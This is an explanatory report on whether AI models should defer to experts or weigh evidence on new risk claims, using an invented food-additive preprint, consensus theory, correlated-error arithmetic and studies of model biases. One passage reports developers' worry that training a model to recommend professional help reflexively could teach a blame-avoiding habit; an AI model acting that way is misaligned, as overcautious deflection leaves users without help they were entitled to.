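# How AI assistants should present new and contested claims about risk: deferring to experts or weighing the evidence

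## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these programs about new dangers, such as a chemical in food, a side effect of a drug, or a new technology. The evidence may be only weeks old, and specialists may not yet agree. The assistant's developers must decide how it should answer in such cases, and one invented example shows the main options.

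Suppose researchers post a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, reporting a link between a common food additive and kidney damage. Among the several thousand adults they studied, early signs of damage were more common in those who ate the most of the additive. Three weeks later a user asks an assistant whether to stop eating the additive. Nobody has written a review of the evidence. The food agency has said only that it knows of no evidence of harm.

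### Four answers

Under a *deference policy*, the assistant states the expert consensus or the official position as its answer. Three weeks is too short for experts to reach a consensus, so the assistant can only report the agency's position: "The food agency knows of no evidence that this additive causes harm."

An assistant following a *direct-assessment policy* weighs all the evidence, including expert opinion, and states its own conclusion. It might say, "You probably don't need to stop. Only one study has found the link, and people who eat a lot of this additive also tend to eat a lot of salty processed food, which could explain it. I'm not certain, and cutting down would have little downside."

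Under a *neutral-listing policy*, the assistant lists the competing views without saying which is better supported. For example, it might say, "Some researchers report a link between the additive and kidney damage. The food agency knows of no evidence of harm."

Under a *separate-reporting policy*, the assistant states separately what experts believe, what the evidence shows and what the assistant itself concludes. For example, it might say, "Experts have not reached a view, and the agency's statement doesn't mention the new study. The study found more kidney damage in heavy consumers of the additive but could not separate its effect from that of the rest of their diet. I think the additive probably didn't cause the damage, but my confidence is low."

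Under deference, expert opinion settles the answer, while under direct assessment it is one input that other evidence can outweigh. The agency's statement that it knows of no evidence of harm could mean that it read the preprint and dismissed it, or that nobody there read it.

### The basic terms

First-order evidence consists of the studies, observations and arguments that bear directly on whether a claim is true. For the additive, it includes the kidney measurements, any animal experiments, and the objection about salty food. Higher-order evidence is evidence about who judges well. If most kidney specialists who read the preprint found it unconvincing, their opinion would be higher-order evidence, while the flaw they found in it would be first-order.

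The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the difference with a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the sufferer still feels lucid. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The gauges are her first-order evidence about the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, because it bears on how far she should trust her arithmetic rather than on how much fuel is in the tank. Philosophers disagree about whether it should make her less confident that she has enough fuel. Similarly, if a developer's tests showed that its assistant often misjudges nutrition studies, that record would be higher-order evidence about the assistant's verdict on the additive.

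Other people's opinions also count as higher-order evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2006) argues that what a reasonable person concludes from a body of evidence is "evidence about the character of her first-order evidence". He treats it as a separate question whether her belief is also evidence for the conclusion itself, since she would not count her own belief among her reasons for it. The term's definition is disputed. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes at least two uses, and the one that matters for assistants is evidence about whether a way of responding to the evidence is reliable.

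An expert consensus is broad agreement among people with relevant expertise *who have examined the question*. After three weeks, many toxicologists may have an opinion about the additive, but few will have worked through the preprint's methods. An official position is what an agency, academy or government says, and it may differ from what experts think. The food agency's sentence is an official position and doesn't show how many specialists agree with it.

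A single paper is no substitute for a consensus either. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reports one test in which a language model, the kind of system assistants run on, judged scientific claims using one expert reference abstract. Its verdicts matched the experts' labels 60.3% of the time. The model may have misread some abstracts, so the figure doesn't only reflect how far a single study differs from the consensus.

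A primary source is the paper that first reports a finding, and a secondary source is a review, textbook or report that assesses such findings. The preprint is a primary source. A review of it would be a secondary one, but nobody has written one yet. Medicine's most formal secondary source is the systematic review, in which reviewers fix a question in advance, find the relevant studies, appraise their quality and combine their findings. The conclusions of systematic reviews can also change. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 by the Cochrane Collaboration, the best-known producer of systematic reviews. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict changed on 512 of them, a third. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firmer answer. For instance, in 2011 reviewers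 asked for better trials of long-term antibiotics against repeat urinary infections in children, and in 2019 they reported a possible, perhaps small, benefit.

In this report, an emerging risk is a possible harm for which the evidence is recent, incomplete or disputed. Food regulators use the term more narrowly. *Emerging risks and horizon scanning*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), defines it as a risk from either a newly identified hazard to which significant exposure may occur, or an unexpected rise in exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard. Until a subject has been evaluated, EFSA calls it an "emerging issue". For 2024 the agency collected 65 emerging issues, characterised 38 of them further and identified seven as emerging risks. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since an issue can fall short because the data are thin. Under EFSA's definition, the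 additive would still be an emerging issue.

Such findings sometimes turn out to matter. Wageningen University & Research's *Emerging Risks and Case Studies* gives the food colouring Red 2G, which EFSA re-evaluated, as an example of a risk that people recognised only because the science had advanced. It also suggests that "hazard" may be the better word early on. A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm, whereas the size of a risk also depends on how much of it people take in. A preprint could be right that the additive damages kidneys without showing whether anyone eats enough of it for that to happen.

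Calibration means matching confidence to accuracy, so that claims given a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. Suppose the assistant estimates a 20% chance that the additive harms kidneys, which it could calculate from how often first reports of harm hold up and how strong this one is. If the additive later proves harmful, the estimate was not necessarily a mistake, because calibration can only be judged over many estimates. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because an assistant could be perfectly calibrated by giving every new alarm the same average probability, which would not help anyone tell one alarm from another.

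### Where an assistant's answer comes from

Developers build the underlying model in two stages. Anthropic says it first pretrained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets, from which the model learned to use language. It then gave the model substantial further training to make it an effective assistant with the values the company wants. When someone uses the product, the model also receives the developer's instructions and any documents it looks up.

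A model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The additive preprint appeared after that date, so a model working from memory would draw on years of text in which the additive was an approved ingredient, plus any food scares about it online.

Older opinion tends to appear more often in such text. Vladika and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, which is public, for the titles of Cochrane reviews and found that the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. They then put the 512 questions with changed verdicts to eight models released between 2023 and early 2025. Six of the eight scored better when the researchers marked them against the outdated verdicts than against the current ones. The effect was small. The gaps for those six ranged from 0.2 to 4.8 points, and the other two models leaned the other way. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32%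 to 41% of their answers, while guessing among the three possible labels would produce about 33%. The title counts are better evidence of a bias towards older opinion than the test scores are. Training text can also lead models away from established opinion, since much of what people write online about scientific findings misrepresents them.

The second stage shapes how readily the model commits itself, how much it hedges, and when it sends the user to a doctor or an agency. Developers set targets for this behaviour in written rules, which can favour either weighing the evidence or deferring to experts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks for confidence that follows the evidence even where official bodies take a different position. A rule that the model should always refer health questions to the authorities would push it towards established opinion. Askell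 and colleagues also worry that training a model to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when that does not serve the person, might teach it a general tendency to protect itself from blame. Models can also miss the targets developers set. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training can lag behind the written rules and cannot cover every situation.

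Developers usually give a model instructions in a system prompt, a text it receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in its Claude apps supplies up-to-date information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually and objectively. A system prompt can include news from after the cutoff. For example, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage about export controls and a suspension from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. The passage tells the model to confirm the events, describe them fairly without personal opinions, point to a linked statement, and check for newer information when it can search. A similar notice about the additive, with a link to the food agency's page, would move the answer towards the official position. Companies that build products on a model write their own instructions, within limits set by the model's developer.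 A debate-practice service, for example, may turn off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, and could then have it argue that the additive is poison.

Retrieval means looking up documents while answering, which is how the assistant could find the preprint. When documents conflict, which one it favours depends partly on who wrote them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, buildings and events, with each version attributed to a different invented source. The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. An assistant with the same preference would favour the agency on the additive.

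Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government source. When the researchers showed a social media user's version twice and the government's once, all 13 models swung to the social media version, by about 30 percentage points on average, although the second copy added no new source. Listing two users who agreed, instead of a single copy, moved the models by only about 6 points. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. The experiment used forced choices between made-up facts and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, so a current assistant with a search tool may do better. But the situation it imitates is common. When forty news sites rewrite one press release about the preprint, the results look a lot like forty separate findings.

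It also matters which collection the assistant searches. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) treats this mathematically, for a literature in which some papers simply repeat what an AI said. Let *s* be the share of papers that do so, *q* the chance that a careful paper is right, and *r* the chance that reviewers accept a paper that dissents from the AI. When the AI is wrong, a summary of the literature still comes out right as long as

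$$s < 1 - \frac{1}{q(1+r)}.$$

With *q* at 0.8, a summary that covers every preprint (*r* = 1) tolerates up to 37.5% of papers repeating the error. If it covers only reviewed papers and reviewers accept half of dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%, and to zero if they accept fewer than one in four. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. Preprint servers have the opposite weakness, because anyone can flood them. In October 2025 arXiv, a large preprint server, stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge of AI-written submissions.

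Vladika and colleagues found that adding just the first search result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, could improve their models' answers. But they also warn that a model may reject what it retrieves and rely on what it memorised instead.

### One disposition, many users

A doctor who misjudges the additive misleads a few dozen patients. Other doctors will be too alarmed or too relaxed about it, so across a country their errors partly cancel out. If 200,000 people ask the same assistant, their answers will vary somewhat with wording, instructions and search results, but the same disposition shapes all the answers, so they share its error. The assistant could reassure all of these people about a harmful additive, or have them all checking labels for a harmless one.

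Askell and colleagues make this point about Claude, describing its decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". They suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and asking which single way of responding would be best for the whole group. They also warn that errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct, and that an assistant that nudges very many people towards its own views could make a society's opinions more alike. Those could include opinions about the additive held by the journalists and junior researchers who had also asked the assistant.

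Uniformity also lets the developer update the assistant's answers all at once, which nobody can do with the doctors' advice. Once the food agency publishes a proper review, the developer can add a line to the system prompt and change what the assistant tells everyone who asks in its apps from that day on.

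## What an expert consensus is and how much it proves

An assistant that defers to expert consensus first has to recognise one. People use the word "consensus" for agreement among specialists who have examined a question, but also for a majority in a poll, an official position or even silence, any of which can exist without that agreement.

### Agreement, polls, official positions and silence

No exact percentage turns agreement into consensus. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén points out in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that a split of 51% to 49% is only a majority, while requiring 100% would exclude many cases that people rightly call a consensus. What a field does with a claim also matters. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but treatment, research and teaching all proceed on the basis that it does. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, considers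 that enough for a consensus.

Researchers can measure agreement by reading what specialists publish. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* discusses a 2013 survey of climate papers in which 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position on human-caused global warming endorsed it. That percentage excludes abstracts that took no position.

A poll counts people whether or not they have studied the question. Steve Fuller, whose work Miller discusses, calls the agreement found in polls "accidental". Respondents may understand the question differently or give the same answer for unrelated reasons, and a pollster can change the result by rewording the question. For example, 850 of 1,000 toxicologists polled about the food additive might call it harmless. If only 30 of the 1,000 have read the preprint, and 18 of those 30 find it worrying, the 85% majority mostly reflects what toxicologists believed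 before the preprint appeared.

An official position may hide disagreement among the experts who wrote it. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a consensus report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. The report did not show how widely they disagreed about which doses were safe. According to historical work cited by Miller, they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if their disagreement became public, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

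Even an honest official statement can add little. Miriam Solomon, as Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, argues that the US National Institutes of Health usually held its consensus conferences too early, when the evidence was insufficient, or too late, when the evidence was already clear and the conference was redundant. Defenders reply that the conferences answer policy questions that ordinary research does not raise, and explain the reasoning behind the answers. That reasoning is often the most useful part for an assistant, because it shows whether the officials considered the new study.

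Experts' silence about an objection can also be evidence that it did not deserve a response. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) sets three conditions for this inference. Experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved an answer, they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and news of the change would have reached the person drawing the inference. Levy thinks all three usually hold for the broad outlines of scientific claims that matter to public policy. They fail for obscure subjects and fine details, such as the exact date of a Bronze Age volcanic eruption, because a change in expert opinion would not make the news.

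The additive case doesn't meet Levy's first condition, because three weeks is too short for toxicologists to have answered the preprint. An assistant with a search tool might learn of a change in expert opinion sooner than most people, but searching doesn't speed up the experts' work. Levy also concedes that someone who wrongly relies on silence as evidence may have no way of noticing the mistake.

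### "No consensus that" and "a consensus that not"

The statement "There is no consensus that the additive harms kidneys" can be true when expert opinion is divided in very different ways, even though it sounds reassuring. The table gives four invented examples for a field of 100 toxicologists.

| State of the field | Think it harms kidneys | Think it does not | Examined it, undecided | Have not examined it |
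|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone has looked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Experts are split | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Experts agree that the evidence is inconclusive | 3 | 3 | 94 | 0 |
| Experts agree that it is harmless | 1 | 96 | 3 | 0 |

The sentence is true in every row, but "The consensus is that the additive does not harm kidneys" is true only in the last. Someone who wants to frighten people can just as easily slant things the other way by saying that there is no consensus that the additive is safe, which is true in the top three rows.

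Dellsén calls widespread disagreement in a large group of scientists a "dissensus". The term describes a split field, but not one in which hardly anyone has studied the question. He also allows for a consensus of probabilities, in which a large enough share of experts give estimates within a narrow range. If nearly all the undecided toxicologists put the chance of harm between 15% and 25%, an assistant could report that as a consensus.

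### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts can agree and be wrong. Miller argues that a consensus gives outsiders a reason to believe a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation for the experts' agreement. He wants to rule out three other explanations. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch. A shared bias or misleading evidence may keep leading them to wrong conclusions. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth, as the geneticists did in 1956.

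Miller sets three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Shared standards.* The experts must mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates agreed on phrases such as "reproductive rights" while leaving their meaning open, so they may have agreed on little more than the wording. Complete agreement on interpretation isn't necessary. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality but all use the same mathematics.
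- *Agreement of different kinds of evidence.* Several methods with different weaknesses should point the same way, and nobody should be ignoring or suppressing contrary results. Miller asks only for apparent agreement, because accepted methods of combining evidence can give different answers from the same studies.
- *Social diversity.* The people who agree should differ in their funding, background and interests. Suppose that many kinds of study found passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies had paid for all of them. The evidence would still look varied, but the companies' money would now explain the agreement better than knowledge does.

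Earlier philosophers had hoped that social conditions alone could show when a consensus indicates knowledge. Aviezer Tucker proposed that it does if it is large, nobody coerced it, and no shared interest or bias explains it. Miller's counterexample is the mistaken belief, dominant for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. No single bias united the experts who held it, but several unrelated pressures favoured it. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

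An outsider applying Miller's conditions would have found the error if they had known about the neglected evidence for bacteria, but few could have known. An assistant that can read old and obscure papers might have a better chance of finding such evidence.

The diversity condition has critics. According to Miller's review, Jacob Stegenga argues that diversity is useful mainly because it brings more evidence into the discussion. He thinks rigorous methods of assessment could restrain personal bias without it, and that too much diversity could make shared assessment harder. Naomi Oreskes judges a consensus by the merits of the theory, such as successful predictions and the agreement of different kinds of evidence. Miller objects that this makes the number of experts irrelevant, since a theory with those merits would deserve belief even if only a minority held it.

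His objection is a problem for deference policies. If an assistant must examine the evidence to find out whether a consensus is trustworthy, it is already doing part of what a direct-assessment policy requires. It can avoid some of this work by checking social facts, such as who paid for the studies, but the ulcer case shows that these facts can look acceptable even when the experts are wrong.

Human-caused global warming is a settled question, and the expert consensus on it clearly meets the conditions for treating a consensus as evidence. Climate scientists share methods and basic physics. Oreskes finds that the theory rests on several kinds of evidence and has made successful predictions. Dellsén adds that climate scientists are a diverse community who disagree about many related matters, so a general habit of conformity is a poor explanation for their agreement here.

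Some materials carry electric current without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory of superconductivity cannot explain. Physicists have proposed many mechanisms for this high-temperature superconductivity but have not agreed on one. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which researchers largely share the same tools but their evidence does not converge. The most common measurements are compatible with several mechanisms, and more discriminating techniques tend to support different ones. Neutron measurements, for example, favour an explanation based on magnetic fluctuations. More physicists, or a more varied group of them, would not settle the question without better evidence.

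The additive also fails the condition about evidence, because only one study of one kind exists. Even if every toxicologist accepted its conclusion, their agreement would add little. A consensus that falls short of Miller's conditions may still be true, and the experts may have good reasons for it, but their agreement gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the claim.

### How many independent opinions a consensus contains

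A hundred experts who trained together and read the same three papers provide less evidence than a hundred who reached their views independently. A standard formula measures how much the experts' shared errors weaken the evidence.

Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates the size of the additive's effect, and that each estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ², a measure of how large the errors typically are. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average estimate then has variance

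$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

An average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the group:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.2, *m* is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. As the group grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling |
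|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.2, increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 adds almost no information, while reducing the correlation to 0.05 makes the original 100 more than three times as informative. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the limits on how much information dependent sources can provide and found them "remarkably low".

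The correlation in the formula is between experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts who agree because each has read good evidence correctly are not making a shared mistake. Agreement among the equivalent of 4.8 independent experts can also still be strong evidence. Suppose five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, and all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the experts are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

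Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations in nine AI models from seven developers by asking them whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen most often by 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy, though some of those errors may reflect doubtful human labels. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

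*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.206, for ten openly available models that judged which of two answers was better. Together, the ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Someone who asks five assistants about the additive therefore gets much less evidence than five independent opinions would provide. The same caution applies when different models give similar estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

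Outsiders rarely know the correlation among human experts, but a little dissent can be a clue to it. Dellsén argues that a consensus with a few dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. If experts copied the majority, nearly all of them would agree, so dissent makes copying a less likely explanation for the consensus. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, presumably because a respected colleague had announced their discovery. In the climate survey, 1.9% of the abstracts that took a position rejected human-caused warming and 1.0% expressed uncertainty. On Dellsén's argument, those few abstracts should slightly strengthen an outsider's confidence in the consensus. The argument doesn't apply where experts could hardly be mistaken, as with the shape of the Earth. It is also weaker when an industry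 has paid for the dissent, because paid dissent is little evidence that everyone else thought independently.

Miller objects to treating independence as the test of a good consensus, because experts who criticise one another's work and divide up the labour can reach better conclusions than people working alone. But if discussion raises the correlation between the errors of 100 experts from 0.1 to 0.2, the formula implies that their average becomes more accurate only if discussion also cuts the variance of each expert's errors by nearly half.

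### What an agency's statement adds to a study

The same kind of arithmetic shows how much the food agency's sentence should reassure someone who has heard about the additive. All the figures in this calculation are invented.

Suppose the chance that the additive harmed kidneys was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before the preprint appeared. Suppose also that a study with this result is four times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

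The agency then says that it knows of no evidence of harm. Agencies often say this about approved ingredients, so the statement would be fairly likely either way. Let its probability be 90% if the additive is harmless and 60% if it is harmful. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{19}\times 4\times\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.14,$$

which is a probability of about 12%.

Suppose instead that the agency reviews the preprint and publishes a reasoned rejection. If it would do so 90% of the time when the additive is harmless but only 10% of the time when it is harmful, the probability of harm falls to about 2%. A user who takes "no evidence of harm" to mean that the agency examined and rejected the study would therefore put the risk at 2%, when the statement supports an estimate of 12%. A reasoned review changes the estimate far more than a bare statement does, which fits Wikipedia's preference for secondary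 sources.

The agency's likelihoods are conditional on the study, so the 60% is the chance that the agency would make its statement if this preprint exists and the additive is harmful. If the agency says the same thing about every approved ingredient without checking for new research, its statement is equally likely whether or not the additive is harmful, and the probability stays at 17%.

Conditioning on the study also keeps the assistant from counting an objection twice. For example, the assistant may have judged the study's result only four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, because people who eat a lot of the additive also eat salty food. If the agency rejected the claim for the same reason, the assistant's estimate already accounts for much of the rejection's weight.

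The final probability of 2% is also lower than the starting probability of 5%. A review that only showed the preprint to be worthless would return the probability to 5%. To lower it further, reviewers need additional evidence that the additive is safe, such as good animal experiments.

Several agencies can provide more evidence than one, but only if they reach their positions separately. If three agencies independently issued the "no evidence" statement, each with the same likelihoods, the probability would fall from 17% to about 6%, but it would fall only to 12% if two of them copied the first.

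### Whether a model can find the consensus

A model cannot reliably defer to experts unless it can identify what they think. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could map expert opinion on superconductivity, where experts have no agreed answer that the model could repeat.

They began with 179,538 papers published between 1950 and 2025 and kept the most-cited 10% from each year, about 17,937 papers. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then scored how strongly each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 for "not relevant" to 5 for "fully supportive", guided by 25 examples that specialists had labelled. It scored 5,446 papers as supporting at least one mechanism, and these supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each.

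The three explanations with the most support were one kind of magnetic fluctuation, vibrations of the crystal lattice, and interactions among the electrons alone. Support for each depended on the material. Copper-based superconductors dominate the literature, so an overall tally would largely reflect opinion about them. Support also changed over time. Lattice vibrations led until physicists discovered the copper-based materials in the late 1980s, after which support spread across several competing explanations. An assistant that reported one consensus for the whole subject would miss these differences between materials and periods.

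Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models can recover the structure of scientific opinion. They point out that many of the patterns match what specialists already know and that the results were stable. They tested stability on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the instructions and abstracts, varying the randomness of the model's output, and using other models. The ranking of mechanisms barely changed, although switching models caused the most disagreement.

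However, stability is weaker evidence than accuracy. All five models in the comparison came from OpenAI, and similar models can make the same mistakes. The scores also measure support in highly cited papers, not the share of physicists who hold a view. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, and cannot distinguish citations that endorse a paper from those that criticise it.

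The choice of weights also matters. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to papers with many citations and to newer research techniques, so a technique introduced 14 years after another counted about twice as much. With these weights, support for lattice vibrations as the cause of superconductivity fell even for superconductors made of a single element, where that is the conventional explanation. They suggest that the drop could show that new interpretations are emerging, but it could also result from the weights.

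The study shows that a model can map the main positions in a large and mature literature, but not that it can judge when those positions amount to a consensus. The method also depends on citations, which take years to accumulate, and a three-week-old preprint about a food additive has almost none. An assistant could still search for specialists who have examined the preprint. If it finds none, it should say so instead of calling the agency's statement a consensus.

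## The case for deferring to experts

An assistant that knows what experts think still needs a reason to repeat their view instead of weighing the evidence itself. The usual reason is accuracy:

1. On questions in their field, experts are right more often than the assistant.
2. When the assistant disagrees with them, it cannot reliably tell which disagreements are the exceptions, where it is right and they are wrong.
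3. So the assistant will be right most often if it always adopts the experts' view.

Suppose toxicologists correctly answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about chemicals, and an assistant working alone would get 750 right. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 300 questions, and the toxicologists will be right on about 225 of those. An assistant that always defers to the toxicologists will also get 900 right. If it instead overrules them on 100 disagreements picked at random, it gains about 25 correct answers and loses about 75, so its score falls to about 850.

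Picking well can reverse this result. Let *p* be the experts' accuracy and *a* the assistant's. Let *h* be the share of true exceptions on which the assistant overrules the experts, and *f* the share of the other disagreements on which it overrules them by mistake. Overruling pays only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{p(1-a)}{a(1-p)}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the experts are right when the two disagree, here 3 to 1. An assistant that spots 40 of its 75 true exceptions but wrongly overrules the toxicologists 45 times scores 895, which is worse than if it had deferred. With only 20 wrong overrulings, it scores 920, which is better than deferring.

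Premise 2 is therefore a matter of degree. If the experts are 99% accurate, the ratio must exceed 33, but if they are 60% accurate and the assistant 55%, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough. Shared mistakes raise the required ratio, and an assistant that learned toxicology from toxicologists' writing will repeat many of their errors. If both are wrong on 80 of the 1,000 questions instead of 25, the assistant is right in only 20 of 190 disagreements, and the ratio must exceed 8.5.

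Premise 1 depends on the words "in their field", and the limits of a field can be hard to define. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of an astrophysicist who predicts a comet's return far better than other people but is no better at seeing that it has arrived. Similarly, toxicologists know what damages kidneys, but whether the additive preprint separated the additive's effects from those of salty food is partly a question for statisticians.

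### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when a person defers to an authority, the authority's belief replaces the person's own reasons for and against a claim rather than being added to them. This is her *preemption thesis*, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing it against being in a hurry.

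Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, adds that a person sets aside the replaced reasons only for claims on which they judge the authority more likely to be right. If toxicologists had reached a verdict on the additive, an assistant following her thesis would stop counting the salty-food objection for or against that verdict, but could still use the objection when judging a different study of processed food.

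She relies mainly on the *track-record argument*, which also comes from Raz. Suppose someone who is wrong more often than an authority makes up their own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. They will be wrong only as often as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes their mind, but at their own higher rate in the rest. Raz concludes that they can match the authority only by letting its judgment replace theirs entirely.

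Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5% of flashes. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

### Blind trust and the total evidence view

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey objects that preemption permits blind trust. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals. The pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his testimony replaces everything else she knows about men and women, she is rational to believe him.

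Zagzebski anticipated this kind of case with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient may refuse because he trusts his judgment that the doctor is a good guide less than his belief that nobody should take so many pills. Lackey finds this inadequate because members of a cult often keep trusting a leader who says outrageous things. The prescription also seems outrageous only in light of what the patient already knows about pills, and preemption requires him to set that evidence aside.

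Lackey also thinks the track-record argument fails on its own terms. It supports always following the authority, which conflicts with refusing the pills. Even if people should always follow the authority, they need not replace their other reasons with the authority's word, because it could outweigh those reasons instead. She also thinks some policies would work better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong.

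Her alternative treats experts as advisers. Jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence, without being told that any witness has settled the verdict. Philosophers call this the *total evidence view*, on which expert opinion is one reason for belief among others, though often a very weighty one. The direct-assessment policy applies the same idea to an assistant.

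Bokros, whose work on deference is cited in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), replies that the case for Lackey's improved policy assumes what it needs to prove. A person can gain by overruling an authority when certain only if they can recognise the authority's mistakes. Anyone who can do that is the better judge of those particular claims, so the authority was never an authority on them.

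This reply is partly a matter of definition. In the invented example, the assistant that scored 920 was a worse judge than the toxicologists overall but still improved on their answers, which one can call an exception to their authority or a limit on its scope. Either way, feeling certain is not enough reason for the assistant to override the toxicologists. Someone has to measure whether it is certain more than three times as often when it is right and they are wrong as when they are right and it is wrong.

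Bokros argues that if you judge someone to be your superior on a claim, you should defer to them on it. A patient whose doctor says to take 4,000 pills an hour can meet this duty either by taking the pills or by no longer judging the doctor to be superior on this point. Bokros tentatively suggests the second option when the doctor's claim was less likely beforehand than the patient being wrong about the doctor. For example, the patient may be 99% sure that the doctor knows best, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take that many pills.

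That rule works only if the patient can reliably tell what is absurd. Grundmann, who defends preemption, points out that true expert judgments can also sound outrageous. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the Earth's equator would lift it about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost no gap. He argues that an expert's word should replace only reasons that belong to the expert's field. A layperson could then still reject a claim on general grounds, and an assistant could reject a toxicologist's figure because the arithmetic behind it is wrong.

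Bokros ends up closer to Lackey than this dispute suggests. Nobody is ever completely certain that someone else is the better judge, so deference should be partial. Let *w* be the probability that the experts are better judges of the claim, *E* their estimate and *S* one's own. The new estimate is then

$$wE + (1-w)S.$$

Suppose toxicologists who have studied an additive estimate a 2% chance of harm, while the assistant's own estimate is 20%. If the assistant is 95% sure that the toxicologists are the better judges, it should say 2.9%. If it is only 60% sure, it should say 9.2%. The assistant's own opinion counts for something unless it is certain that the experts are better judges, so Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is correct in nearly all real cases. But a layperson consulting an expert should usually be so sure the expert is the better judge that the layperson's own opinion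 hardly matters. For well-studied questions, then, deference and weighing give almost the same answer.

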